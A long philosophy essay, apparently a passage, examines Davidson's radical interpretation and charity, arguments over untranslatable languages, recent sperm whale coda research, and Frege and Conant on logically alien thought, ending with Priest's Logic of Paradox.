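Radical interpretation is working out what a creature means and believes from its behaviour and surroundings, with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of its mind. What people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe. If we knew either the visitor's meanings or its beliefs, we could work out the other, but at the start we know neither. Davidson allows the interpreter one piece of evidence. She can tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without yet knowing what the sentence means.

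Suppose a more cooperative visitor spends a week beside a lake, and an interpreter writes down what it says and what is happening at the time.

| Utterance | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| *Tiva sen* | A gull flies over |
| *Tiva lak* | A gull floats on the water |
| *Moru sen* | A duck flies over |
| *Tiva lak* | At dusk, a white plastic bag floats far out |

The first three entries suggest that *tiva* means "gull", *moru* means "duck", *sen* means "is flying" and *lak* means "is floating". If so, the visitor should say *moru lak* when it sees a duck on the water. If it does this the first time it sees one, the interpreter has more reason to trust her guess and some reason to think that the visitor's thoughts have parts it can recombine.

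But she has assumed something about the visitor's beliefs. *Tiva sen* might mean that the lake has frozen, and the visitor might believe, absurdly, that the lake freezes whenever a gull passes. This strange meaning and belief would explain the utterance just as well as ordinary ones. Nothing in the notebook rules out this pair or endless others. The interpreter can make progress only by holding either the meaning or the belief fixed while she works out the other.

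Under the principle of charity, the interpreter holds belief steady. She assumes that the speaker is, by her own standards, mostly right and mostly consistent, and looks for meanings that fit this assumption. Davidson calls charity "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". Without it she cannot even identify a mistake, because whether a sentence is mistaken depends on what it means.

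The plastic bag example shows how charity leaves room for error. *Tiva* may mean "white thing", in which case what the visitor said at dusk was true, or it may mean "gull", in which case the visitor made a mistake anyone might make in that light. The interpreter can row the visitor out to the bag. If it still says *tiva lak* with the bag at arm's length, she should revise her translation. If it takes the sentence back, she should attribute the first remark to the poor light. Davidson's example is a friend who watches a ketch sail by and admires the handsome yawl. The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. If the friend has good eyes and a clear view, he has probably seen the mast correctly and uses "yawl" differently than we do.

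If the interpreter succeeds, she has a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the visitor's sentences is true, for example that *tiva sen* is true if and only if a gull is flying over. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, explains why it is not enough for these statements to be correct. The Spanish sentence "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if grass is green, since snow is in fact white and grass is in fact green, but "Grass is green" does not translate it. The interpreter can help exclude such pairings by requiring each word to contribute in the same way to every sentence it appears in, and by applying charity first to basic cases, in which what speakers say varies with what is visibly going on around them. More than one theory may still fit. Davidson accepted this and thought that the remaining differences did not matter.

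Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, objects that charity is a bad guide to scientific talk. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and an interpreter who tried to read most of their claims about phlogiston as true would misunderstand them. The objection is right about theories, but it only slightly weakens the case for charity as a starting point, because the same chemists had thousands of true beliefs about flasks, flames and weights. Sankey agrees that a false theory does not make all of its holder's beliefs false.

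So whenever an interpreter succeeds, she finds a speaker who mostly agrees with her. Ernie Lepore, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), traces this to the role of causes. The interpreter decides what a sentence is about by finding something that prompts both the speaker's utterance and her own response. With the untranslatable visitor, she keeps recording utterances but never finds such a shared cause or any pattern. Davidson has to show that she fails because there is nothing to find.

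### "Largely true but not translatable"

To call the visitor's sounds a language even though we cannot translate them, we need a criterion for being a language that does not depend on translation. Davidson found two proposals in the relativists' metaphors. The first is that a language *organises* the world or our experience of it, and the second is that it *fits* them.

He uses the example of a closet to reject the idea that a language organises the world. Someone who organises a closet arranges the shoes and shirts in it, and would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself without touching them. Similarly, a language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it, and to say that the visitor sorts them differently, we have to pick out things that both languages sort. We can say that the visitor has a single word for gulls and floating bags because we have words for gulls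 and for bags. We can recognise this local difference because we can translate much else in the visitor's language. He also rejects the idea that a language organises experience. If experience consists of episodes such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, a language that sorts those episodes is already very like ours.

The second proposal concerns whole sentences, since these are what fit the evidence or fail to. Davidson argues that for a theory to fit all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply for it to be true, and that talk of fitting the facts adds nothing. An alien scheme would then be a language that is "largely true but not translatable". He argues that our understanding of what it is for a language's sentences to be true depends on translating them. He draws on the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each of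 its sentences, a statement like this: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The right-hand side translates the sentence quoted on the left. We can write no such statements for the visitor's sentences, so Davidson sees little hope of using "true but untranslatable" as a test for an alien scheme.

The whole case against complete failure depends on this step, and it is not convincing. Aune (1987), in *Conceptual Relativism*, replies that when we call a remark true, we mean that things are as the remark describes them. That is a relation between the remark and the things, and it does not involve translation. Sankey supports the same point with an example. He imagines a field linguist who has mastered a language, Alien, which she cannot translate into English. She notices that attaching a certain Alien predicate to the name of a sentence produces a new sentence that speakers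 can assert exactly when they can assert the original. "Is true" behaves like this in English, so she has good reason to take the predicate for the Alien word for truth. If so, we have a general idea of truth, and truth in English is one case of it.

Davidson could answer that she recognises the predicate only because she already understands Alien. He would be right, so the example cannot help with a visitor whom nobody understands. But the example does separate truth from translation into English, and Davidson's argument depends on the two being inseparable.

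Davidson's own method raises another problem for him. The interpreter by the lake used the notion of truth to translate the visitor's sentences, by asking when it held them true. As Goldberg notes, this reverses Tarski's approach, which took translation for granted and used it to explain truth. If we understand truth well enough to start on a language before translating a word of it, we must have some grasp of truth apart from translation. A Davidsonian can say that this grasp is useless until we connect it with particular sentences, and that making the connection just is translating them. That may well be so, but then the conclusion is only about which truths we could identify, and it leaves open whether there could be others.

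Another worry is that organising and fitting may not be the only candidates. Goldberg raises it but sets it aside because he thinks Davidson's argument against partial failure of translation, if it worked, would rule out complete failure as well.

### Different concepts or different beliefs

In a partial failure, we can translate some of what the visitor says but not the rest. Davidson argues that we could never use the part we understand to establish that its concepts differ from ours. Suppose the visitor goes on saying *tiva lak* when the bag is at arm's length. We can say that its concept covers more than gulls, or that it has our concept and the odd belief that some gulls are made of plastic. Either description works if we adjust the rest of the theory. Davidson concludes that no principle or evidence can force us to attribute a disagreement to concepts rather than beliefs, so the idea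 of a different conceptual scheme has no clear content here either.

Davidson adds that we should not conclude that everyone shares a single scheme, because we cannot make sense of schemes being the same if we cannot make sense of their differing. Goldberg finds this odd. If Davidson is right that all languages can be translated into one another, they form a set that excludes mere noises. That contrast seems enough for us to call what the languages share a scheme.

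The main argument concludes too quickly that there is no difference because there is no sharp line. Children differ from adults, though no sharp line separates them. A person who has never heard of prime numbers does not disagree with us about whether 91 is prime. She lacks the concept, and it would be perverse to say that she has it and holds many strange opinions about it, whereas in the case of the bag either description is tolerable.

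Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, develops this kind of case into a general reply. He thinks Davidson refuted only one notion of a conceptual scheme, which Wang calls Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. On this notion, a scheme is a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true, and two schemes differ when one side holds true many sentences that the other holds false. In Wang's example of a real clash, a traditional Chinese physician says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes a painful spleen. In Wang's account, a Western physician would not call this false. She cannot see what would count for or against it, and the question of its truth does not arise for her. Wang calls this a truth-value gap. If he is right, two schemes can differ without either side's sentences being "largely true" for the other, and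 the argument from Tarski does not apply.

A Davidsonian can reply that plenty of Western physicians would call the claim false because there is no such thing as an excess of yin. Whether it is false or neither true nor false looks like another choice that the evidence does not settle. A second reply, more important for the visitor, is that people with different schemes in Wang's sense have a good deal in common to begin from. Wang explains the Chinese theory to his readers in English, and a doctor can train in both traditions. Wang also holds that human beings share basic concepts of lasting objects, space, time and the self, and that the more advanced schemes of different cultures all work on the common-sense experience these concepts make possible. He gives good reason to doubt that Davidson abolished conceptual schemes, but his examples do not include an untranslatable speaker.

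The same is true of Sankey's defence of Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Hilary Putnam had complained that it is incoherent to say that Galileo's notions have no equivalent in our language and then describe them at length. Sankey answers that this would be incoherent only if you described them in the same language into which they can't be translated. Kuhn and Feyerabend were comparing special vocabularies within a larger language. Feyerabend explains in English what "impetus" meant in the older physics and then shows, without contradiction, that it can't be defined in Newtonian mechanics. Sankey adds that someone can argue that a language is untranslatable without giving the meaning of any of its sentences, so the claim does not refute itself. These points answer Putnam's complaint, but Davidson had already allowed that we can be clear about failures of translation when they are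 local enough, and in the visitor's case there is no successful translation surrounding the failure.

### A chain of translators

Davidson considers one way we could get evidence of a language that we cannot translate at all. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian cannot be translated into English. Small differences could add up along the chain, as they do between neighbouring dialects, until the last language was completely alien to us. We would believe that the Plutonian speaks because a Saturnian, whom we understand, translates what it says.

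He answers by asking how we recognised that the Saturnian was translating. The Saturnian may have told us so, or we may have taken him to be telling us so. But then we would wonder whether we had translated his words correctly.

Davidson's doubt is too quick, because we could check what the Saturnian means. We could ask him to translate between French and English, then between German and Japanese, and have human bilinguals mark the results. If he did well every time, we would have as much reason to render his word as "translate" as we have for any other entry in our dictionary of his language. We would have no reason to suppose that the word means something else when he applies it to Plutonian. Under the principle of charity, we should also count him right about most things, and he presumably knows what he is doing. Davidson's doubt therefore conflicts with his own account of interpretation.

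He could have given a better answer. If every Plutonian sentence could be translated into Saturnian, and every Saturnian sentence into English, we could translate Plutonian in two steps. So the two-step translation fails only if the Saturnian translates some Plutonian sentences into Saturnian sentences that we cannot translate. Suppose we test the Saturnian by hiding a parcel while only the Plutonian watches. The Plutonian makes some sounds, and the Saturnian tells us to look behind the red door. After a hundred successes we would be sure that the Plutonian's sounds say where the parcel is, but by then we would have translated those sounds. We can therefore translate into English whatever we can check in this way, and for the rest we have only the Saturnian's word.

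The Saturnian's word should still count for something. Most people cannot follow a long mathematical proof, but they reasonably believe that it is a proof when mathematicians say so, because mathematicians have been reliable about things that other people can check. Similarly, if the Saturnian, who has been right about French and about the parcels, reported that the Plutonian spent the evening talking about a subject for which English has no words, we would have a reason to believe him. With more translators between the speaker and us, so little could reach English that even the parcel test failed, and we would be relying on reports about reports. Those reports would be weaker evidence, but they would still give us some reason to believe that there was a language none of whose sentences we could translate.

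So the chain seems to survive Davidson's answer. It also bears on McDowell's suggestion that our idea of a thinker extends as far as mutual intelligibility does. If understanding can fail over a long enough chain, we can read the suggestion in two ways. It could require that any two thinkers be able to understand each other, which would exclude the speaker at the far end. Or it could require only that a series of interpreters connect them, each of whom understands the next. The second reading is more generous, and nothing in the idea of recognising someone as "more of us" seems to rule it out, though even on this reading the distant speaker is intelligible to someone.

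### Learning a language without translating it

A human being might also come to understand the visitor without being able to translate what it says. Sankey, following Kuhn and Feyerabend, points out that infants learn a first language with no earlier language to translate it into. Adults can learn a second language by living among its speakers, and bilinguals do not translate in their heads while they talk. Someone could therefore learn Alien from scratch and find that they could not translate much of it into English. The interpreter could also exercise charity without translating, by crediting the speakers with sensible beliefs while thinking in Alien herself.

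Whorf may have been in this position. Aune discusses his account of Nootka, a language of the Pacific coast of North America. Whorf translated one Nootka sentence as "he invites people to a feast", but complained that this imposes a subject and a predicate that the original lacks. He divided the sentence into elements for boiling, the result of boiling, eating, those who eat, and going to get. His crude paraphrase was that someone goes for eaters of cooked food. Aune concludes that "translation" has a weak sense, in which a rough paraphrase is enough, and a strong sense, which requires the parts of the two sentences to correspond closely. Nootka can be translated into English only in the weak sense. But Aune argues that Whorf's trouble matching the two languages doesn't show that he failed to understand Nootka, because the test of understanding is whether he could talk successfully with its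 speakers.

This is a strong objection to making translation a condition of being a language. The natural reply is that a bilingual speaker can add the new words to English. English took "taboo" from Tongan, and in principle it could take over the whole of Alien. Sankey answers that changing English is not the same as translating into it, and that a sentence does not become true or false only when English adopts it. He is right, but a Davidsonian loses little by giving up translatability into present-day English, as long as any language must still be one that we could learn to understand. McDowell had already said that by "ours" he did not mean "our present concepts".

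The visitor was supposed to be a harder case than this, since no amount of living with it would help. Sankey's main objection to Davidson applies here. Sankey distinguishes what makes something a language from how we could tell that it is one. Organising the world in a certain way may be part of what makes something a language, whether or not anybody can check that a given activity does so. Davidson infers from the lack of a test that the idea makes no sense. This is verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has meaning only if it can be verified. Most philosophers have given it up as a general doctrine, because we seem to understand many claims that nobody could check.

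The best reply comes from Davidson's later writings, in passages that Goldberg collects. Davidson came to say that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means, and that being publicly available is part of what makes something a language. This doctrine is only about meaning, so one can hold it and still believe there are uncheckable facts about stars or dinosaurs. It is also fairly plausible. Children learn what "gull" means from how other people use the word, and it is hard to see where any part of its meaning that no observer could detect would come from. If no possible observer could interpret the visitor, however much it knew and however long it watched, then nothing seems to make the visitor's sounds mean one thing rather than another.

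But the doctrine concerns an adequately equipped interpreter, and humans may not qualify. The visitor's sentences might each last a month, depend on a sense we lack, or refer back to ten thousand earlier sentences at once. Goldberg takes Davidson's position to imply that *we* could interpret every language, because charity credits speakers with roughly what we would believe in their place. This assumes that we could put ourselves in their place. Thomas Nagel thought Davidson's view amounted to idealism, since it seems to limit reality to what we can think about. The argument from publicity shows at most that any speaker must be intelligible to some possible interpreter, who need not be human.

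Whether the visitor counts as a speaker therefore depends on who "nobody" includes. If no human could ever understand it but another of its kind could, Davidson has given no good reason to deny that it speaks. If no possible being could understand it, the claim that it speaks seems to have no content. A human observer might not be able to tell which case applied, although finding a second visitor that answered the first would help.

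### Sperm whales

Sankey thinks people often recognise a language before they can translate any of it. Cryptographers know a message is in code before they break it, scholars identify fragments of dead languages they cannot yet read, and travellers can tell that the people around them are talking. In all these cases, though, we know that human beings produced the words, and we know a lot about what human beings talk about. We know much less about what sperm whales might talk about.

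Sperm whales live in stable families of females and their young. These families belong to larger clans, each with its own dialect. When the whales socialise, they exchange codas, short patterns of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Biologists have identified about 150 types of coda worldwide by the number and timing of the clicks. If codas differed only in type, the system would be a fixed list of signals.

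Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, found more structure than this. They analysed 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales of one Caribbean clan, recorded between 2005 and 2018, some with tags attached to the animals. They separated a coda's rhythm (the relative spacing of its clicks) from its tempo (its overall length), and found 18 rhythms in place of the 21 coda types earlier researchers had listed for the clan. They also described two features that depend on the surrounding exchange. One is "rubato", in which a whale gradually lengthens or shortens its codas from one to the next. The other is the "ornament", an extra click at the end of about 4 per cent of codas. The whales can combine the four features to produce many more distinguishable codas than the list of types suggested.

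The evidence that whales notice these features comes from how they respond to each other. When codas from two whales overlapped, their lengths differed by 0.099 seconds on average, less than the 0.129 seconds expected if the whales matched only the type of coda. In one exchange, a whale closely followed the changing length of its partner's codas while using a different number of clicks. The other whale was also more likely to join in, pause or stop after an ornamented coda than after a plain one (odds ratio 1.56, p = .009).

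*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026) is about the sound of the clicks. It builds on earlier work that divided codas into two kinds by their resonant frequencies, much as phoneticians classify vowels. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks*, the researchers examined 3,948 codas that 15 whales produced between 2014 and 2018. Codas with one resonance (a-codas) are generally longer than those with two (i-codas). The i-codas come in a short and a long form, rather like short and long vowels in Latin. A click at the edge of a coda sometimes has the quality of the neighbouring coda instead of its own, as human speech sounds take on features of the sounds next to them.

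There may also be patterns across whole sequences. In *Rhythm of the Deep*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) used existing audio models, without retraining them, to sort the clicks and codas in a set of 1,952 codas by how they sound. The last coda partly predicts the next one, and they found that also knowing the coda before it improves the prediction. *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* (2023) describes training a generative network on 2,209 codas of the five most common types and then probing what it had learned. This makes it possible to look for important features of the sounds without first guessing what the sounds mean. The paper also reports that the two most common types make up 65 per cent of recorded codas. A system that could carry many messages might therefore carry rather few in practice, unless the finer variations within a type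 matter to the whales.

None of this shows that codas mean anything in the sense that concerns Davidson. Musicians also vary their tempo, follow each other and add ornaments. In *Using Rhythmic Notation and Musical Analysis on Animal Communication*, Davitt, Eckelberry and colleagues (2026) transcribed codas, human music and randomly generated rhythms into Western notation. The transcribed codas resembled the human rhythms in accuracy and complexity. We would expect this kind of structure if whales talk, but we might also expect it if they sing together.

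Biologists know that some codas carry information. *Evidence of social learning across symbolic cultural barriers in sperm whales* (2023) describes "identity codas", the types a clan uses most, which researchers use to tell clans apart. Some codas also help to identify the individual caller, although *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) notes that one common type does not reliably distinguish members of a family. In *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world'*, Simms (2026) reports that thousands of recordings from the Mediterranean suggest that the population there is splitting into two groups that sound different. But a sound can carry information that the speaker does not assert, as a Scottish accent does about where someone comes from.

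For radical interpretation we would need to link particular codas to particular circumstances, as the interpreter did at the lake. Bassi (2026) goes some way towards this in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, reporting that several whales in the eastern Caribbean shortened the intervals between their clicks when vessels were around, and used one click pattern more than another. This doesn't show that the whales were commenting on the ships, since people also speak differently beside a busy road without talking about the traffic. A whale producing a coda would count as holding something true only if the coda could be right or wrong, and nobody has yet shown that of any coda.

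ScienceAlert reports that Beguš and colleagues call the codas a "communication system" rather than a language. They compare some features of codas with the tones that distinguish words in Mandarin, but warn that "the meanings conveyed by sperm whale codas have not been established", in a passage quoted in a Gizmodo article that SoylentNews reposted. So the whales do not yet give Sankey an example of a language that people recognised before translating it. But they do count against Putnam's claim that if we cannot interpret an organism's noises at all, we can think of it only as an animal responding to stimuli. The researchers have not interpreted a single coda, yet they have found good evidence that whales learn the system, control it and adjust it to one another.

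The whales' responses to one another's codas could persuade them that it was a language. Suppose a whale returned from a dive and produced a certain coda, and others that had not been with it swam straight to the squid it had found. Suppose also that they stopped relying on a whale whose codas had repeatedly sent them to empty water. This would be good evidence that the coda could be right or wrong, and it would give us a rough translation, something like "squid over there". The first convincing evidence of meaning would probably also provide some translation, as the parcel test did with the Plutonian, and to this extent Davidson was right to connect the two.

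After that, researchers could recognize codas as meaningful well before they could translate them. According to the same article, Beguš's team hopes to understand and use about 20 sperm whale expressions by 2031, including verbs for diving and sleeping. If the team succeeded, and also found hundreds of other codas that whales combine with those 20 and that change what the listeners do next, it would have good reason to think that the other codas meant something, even if decades of further work failed to reveal what. Davidson could call this a local failure against a background of successful translation. But that background would consist of only 20 expressions, and he does not say how small it can get before we should stop calling the rest speech.

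## A being that reasons by different logical laws

Now suppose the visitor's language is easy. Within a month the interpreter has a dictionary, and the visitor passes every test she can devise about gulls, ducks and plastic bags. But it also says that the lake is frozen, agrees that the lake is not frozen, and sees no problem. When she points to its spacecraft and asks whether it is identical with itself, the visitor says no. The visitor seems to think, but by logical laws that contradict ours.

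The German mathematician and philosopher Gottlob Frege imagined beings that reason by different logical laws in 1893, in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*. He wanted to show that arithmetic is part of logic. According to the translators' introduction to the 2013 translation, this meant identifying a small number of basic logical laws and deriving the laws of arithmetic from them without gaps. Arithmetic would then be as secure as logic, so the nature of logical laws mattered a good deal.

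### Laws of logic and habits of mind

Some of Frege's contemporaries accepted psychologism, the view that logical laws describe how human minds work. On this view, the law that every object is identical with itself records the fact that people cannot help thinking so. Frege replied that a law about what people take to be true is not a law about what is true, since everyone might believe something false. The law of identity also mentions no people or dates, unlike a statement about what people in 1893 find impossible to believe.

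A determined psychologistic logician can dismiss this, since she claimed only that logic describes habits of inference. Frege uses the aliens to challenge her. If logic describes human minds, other minds might obey other laws, and if we met them, she could only report that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege would say that we had found "a hitherto unknown type of madness". He would also ask which of us is right. If she grants that the question makes sense, she accepts a standard for thinking that does not come from psychology.

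She may refuse to allow it, but then she has trouble recommending her own theory. Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, explains that when she calls psychologism true, she can mean only that creatures like us cannot help believing it. The aliens may find it false, both of themselves and of us, and she has no standpoint left from which to call them mistaken.

This is a good argument against psychologism, but it doesn't exclude the aliens. Someone could agree with Frege that logical laws are laws of truth and still suppose that some beings think by other laws and always get things wrong. Frege needs a further argument to show that such beings would not be thinking.

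### Disagreeing and merely differing

Conant finds that argument in Frege's foreword and presents it as a dilemma. The visitor's judgements either conflict with ours or merely differ from them. If they conflict, then when the visitor says the lake is not frozen, it means to deny the interpreter's assertion that it is. Denying a claim means ruling it out, so the visitor must treat "frozen" and "not frozen" as excluding each other, and to that extent it shares our logic. If the judgements merely differ, the visitor no more disagrees with us than, in Conant's comparison, "the moos of two different cows" disagree. It makes sounds that we do not make, and we have no reason to call what it does thinking.

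The interpreter has entered *ne* in her dictionary as "not", because the visitor says *tiva sen* when a gull is flying over and *ne tiva sen* when none is. If the visitor now routinely says both about the same gull at the same moment, she has lost her evidence for that entry. A better guess would be that *ne* means "so they say" or marks politeness. An occasional contradiction would not undermine the entry, since people also contradict themselves, usually without noticing. The principle of charity already required her to look for a mostly consistent speaker, and Frege's argument gives her a reason to follow it.

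Frege's dilemma does not depend on an observer, although Conant sometimes puts its conclusion in terms of recognition, saying that we could not recognise the aliens as reasoning at all. That version invites Sankey's reply to Davidson, that a thing may exist whether or not anybody can tell. But two judgements conflict only if the truth of one would exclude the truth of the other, and this is so whether or not anyone notices. If none of a being's states excluded any other, it could not disagree with us or with what it had thought the day before, and nothing could count against anything it thought. Because Frege's argument concerns what thinking is, it is stronger than Davidson's argument about translation.

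A different weakness of the dilemma is that it does not say how much logic an alien must share with us to contradict us. Frege's example is a being that denies one law, the law of identity, but the argument ends with a being that has no logic at all. There may be many possible beings between these two that share the laws they need to disagree with us but reject others.

### From Descartes's God to Wittgenstein's ladder

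Conant reaches a more surprising conclusion through an old dispute about whether God could make a contradiction true. Thomas Aquinas held that God can do everything possible, and that making a contradiction true is not among the possible things. Descartes thought this still limited God's power. He wrote that God could have made contradictories true together but gave us minds that cannot conceive of it. He compared God's power to a mountain, which we can touch but cannot put our arms around, to explain how we can believe in something we cannot conceive. On Conant's reading, Descartes held that the laws of logic are only contingently necessary, because they bind us as a result of how God made our minds, and he could have made them differently.

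Without God, this view is very like psychologism. Conant finds a modern version in Hilary Putnam's early work, where future science takes God's place. It once seemed self-evident that nobody could return to her starting point by travelling in a straight line, but physics showed that this might happen. Putnam concluded that any truth, even a law of logic, might be revised. He later made an exception for what he called the minimal principle of contradiction, that not every statement is both true and false. Rational argument depends on this principle, so no rational argument could persuade us to give it up. Later still, he decided that we cannot make clear sense of the question whether logic could be revised.

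Conant traces this last position back to Kant, for whom logic contains the rules of thought as such, not just of human thought. These rules do not describe the world but only set out the conditions under which the understanding agrees with itself, so anything that violated them altogether would not be thought. Frege adopted this idea, writing that the laws of logic prescribe how one ought to think "if one is to think at all". But he also held that they are truths about absolutely everything, much as the laws of physics are truths about matter.

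Conant argues that Frege cannot consistently hold both his account of judgement and the Kantian view of logic. In Frege's account, a person first grasps a thought, which may be true or false, and then recognises it as true. To judge that a law of logic is true, she would first have to understand what it would be for the law to be false. But on the Kantian view, the idea of a law of logic being false has no content for her to understand.

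In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein holds that a genuine proposition divides the ways things could be into those that make it true and those that make it false. Nothing could make "Either it is raining or it is not" false, so it conveys no information. Conant applies similar reasoning to Frege's apparent conclusion that illogical thought is impossible. Someone who says "There are no blicks" without having given "blick" a meaning has not reported a discovery. Likewise, if we cannot grasp what "illogical thought" stands for, we cannot grasp what we are calling impossible.

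Other readers of the *Tractatus*, including Peter Geach and P. M. S. Hacker, took Wittgenstein to mean that there are truths about logic which nobody can state but which a certain kind of nonsense can convey. Conant sees this as another version of Descartes's mountain, a thought that we can touch but not grasp. On his own reading, there is neither a limit nor anything beyond it. People who talk about illogical thought haven't decided what they mean by the phrase, and they mistake their indecision for a barrier. Wittgenstein compared his book to a ladder that the reader should throw away after climbing it, and Conant thinks the reader should also throw away the doctrine that illogical thought is impossible. Strandberg (2021), in a review of *The Logical Alien*, writes that Conant answers neither yes nor no to the question whether there could be a logical alien.

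### The greatest prime number

*The Logical Alien* (2020), edited by Sofia Miguens, reprints Conant's paper with responses by eight philosophers and some 700 pages of his replies. Much of the criticism is historical. According to Spinelli's review of the book, Adrian Moore argues that the passages in which Descartes makes necessary truths contingent are aberrations, not his official view. According to Wannberg's review, Matthew Boyle thinks Conant underestimated how far Kant and Frege diverge. Two critics defend Frege. Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, disputes Conant's account of Frege on the necessity of logic and, on Spinelli's summary, makes Frege more of a Kantian than most readers do. Barry Stroud also doubts Conant's reading of Frege.

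These critics may well be right about the history, but the dilemma does not depend on who first held it. Stroud has a more damaging objection, which Spinelli develops, that Conant's reasoning would also discredit valid mathematical proofs. Mathematicians often show that something is false by supposing it true and deriving a contradiction. For example, to prove that there is no greatest prime, we suppose that there is one. We could then list all the primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the resulting number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so its prime factors are not on the list, even though the list contains every prime. This contradiction shows that there is no greatest prime. But if an impossible supposition has no sense, its denial has none either, and the proof establishes nothing.

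Conant's 1991 paper contains some material for a reply. The *Tractatus* distinguishes what is senseless, such as a contradiction, from what is nonsense. A contradiction conveys no information, but it is properly formed and belongs to the symbolism, so perhaps a mathematician can calculate with it. But Frege's dilemma looks just like the proof that there is no greatest prime. We suppose that there is a being whose thoughts contradict ours but who shares none of our logic, and we find that the supposition undermines itself. If this kind of argument entitles us to say that there is no greatest prime, it should also entitle us to say that there is no such being.

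Spinelli traces the disagreement to the assumption that to grasp a thought is to grasp what the world would have to be like for it to be true, and for it to be false. He takes this assumption to be central to Charles Travis's chapter, which he considers the most important of the responses. His own criticism resembles some of what Travis says. Without the assumption, we can understand an impossible supposition well enough to reject it. Edmund Husserl distinguished strings such as "but or home", which have no meaning, from phrases such as "round square", which have a meaning that nothing could fit. We can wonder whether there are round squares and explain why there are none.

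Frege's own book contains an even better example. One of its axioms, Basic Law V, leads to a contradiction, as Bertrand Russell told him in 1902. For nine years Frege had believed the axiom, drawn conclusions from it and defended it in print. It would be strange to say that he had never had a thought there to believe. (He was no logical alien for all that, since he saw at once that the contradiction was a disaster.)

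In his replies, Conant changes his account of where Frege went wrong. In 1991 he had treated Frege's conception of judgement as Kantian and blamed Frege's error on the idea that logic is a science. He now finds fault with the conception of judgement itself. Frege split judging into two acts, thinking something and recognising that it is true, so that the thought is complete before anyone judges it. Conant now holds that for Kant and Wittgenstein the basic case is simply judging that something is so, and that merely entertaining a thought is a different and derivative case. This separates Kant from Frege more sharply, as Boyle had urged. It is also meant to support the claim that there is no thought to entertain unless there is a judgement to make.

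Spinelli's answer seems right. Even if we had to be able to make judgements before we could entertain thoughts, we might still be able to entertain an impossible thought, and we do make judgements about impossible things, for example that they are impossible. Husserl accepted that entertaining derives from judging and still held that absurd thoughts have content. Stroud also doubts that anything could explain why necessary truths are necessary, but Conant can agree, since he refuses to offer an explanation. So the dilemma supports the plain conclusion that a being would not be a thinker if none of its thoughts excluded any others, and Conant has not shown that this conclusion is nonsense.

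### Madness on the ward

Wannberg, a clinical psychologist, complains that nobody tests these ideas on a real case in over a thousand pages. Frege's remark about madness suggests one. *Penser comme un Autre*, a French version of her review, describes two kinds of speech that psychiatrists deal with. Some patients, whom doctors call paranoid, reason from premises that look mad. Others, often diagnosed with schizophrenia, may say things that look like pure nonsense.

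The two kinds of speech correspond quite well to the two sides of Frege's dilemma. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may infer that the new van outside belongs to them and that he should close the curtains. The inference is ordinary, and we can disagree with him because we follow it. When another patient's sentences have no order that anyone can find, we cannot say what he believes or whether we disagree with it. No sensible doctor concludes from this that he is not a thinker, since he may have talked normally last year, and this morning he may have asked for tea and complained when he got coffee. The dilemma applies to a being whose states never exclude one another, so it would be a bad mistake to apply it to a person because of one stretch of speech. Wannberg doubts that a purely logical approach can bridge the gap between doctor and patient, or show that nothing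 can bridge it.

### Refusing to accept a classical law

Neither patient has different logical laws, so they test only the extremes. Some logicians fall in between, because they reject laws that Frege accepted. Intuitionists, for example, reject the law of excluded middle, which says that for every statement, either it or its negation is true. A classical logician accepts that a hundred consecutive sevens either occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of pi or do not, but an intuitionist won't accept this until somebody has a way to prove one or the other. Spinelli observes that neither side seriously doubts that the other is thinking logically.

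Intuitionists are not very alien, though, because their logic is closely related to classical logic. Spinelli cites the result that, in the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", a statement has a classical proof exactly when its double negation has an intuitionistic one. So an intuitionist can never consistently deny an instance of excluded middle. She declines to assert some things we assert, whereas the laws of Frege's aliens "flatly contradicted ours".

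The philosopher Graham Priest goes further and thinks that some contradictions are true. His favourite example is the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it says. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Most logicians look for a way to block this reasoning, but Priest accepts it and concludes that the sentence is both true and false.

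In classical logic this would be a catastrophe, because anything at all follows from a contradiction. Let *p* be "The Liar is true" and let *q* be "The moon is made of cheese". The classical argument is short:

1. *p*
2. not-*p*
3. *p* or *q* (from 1, since "or" requires only one side to be true)
4. *q* (from 2 and 3, since the first side has been ruled out)

In 1979 Priest published a system called the Logic of Paradox in which this argument fails. Every sentence is true, false or both. As usual, not-*p* is true if *p* is false, and false if *p* is true. "*p* or *q*" is true if at least one side is true, and false if both sides are false. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true, counting sentences that are both true and false as true.

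Now let *p* be both true and false, and let *q* be false only.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |
| not-*p* | Yes, because *p* is false | Yes, because *p* is true |
| *p* or *q* | Yes, because *p* is true | Yes, because both sides are false |
| *q* | No, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |

Both premises, *p* and not-*p*, are at least true, and *q* is not true at all, so *q* does not follow from them. Line 3 is fine, since "*p* or *q*" is at least true. The table also shows that the mistake is in line 4, where the classical logician assumes that the truth of not-*p* rules out *p*. It doesn't here, because *p* is also true.

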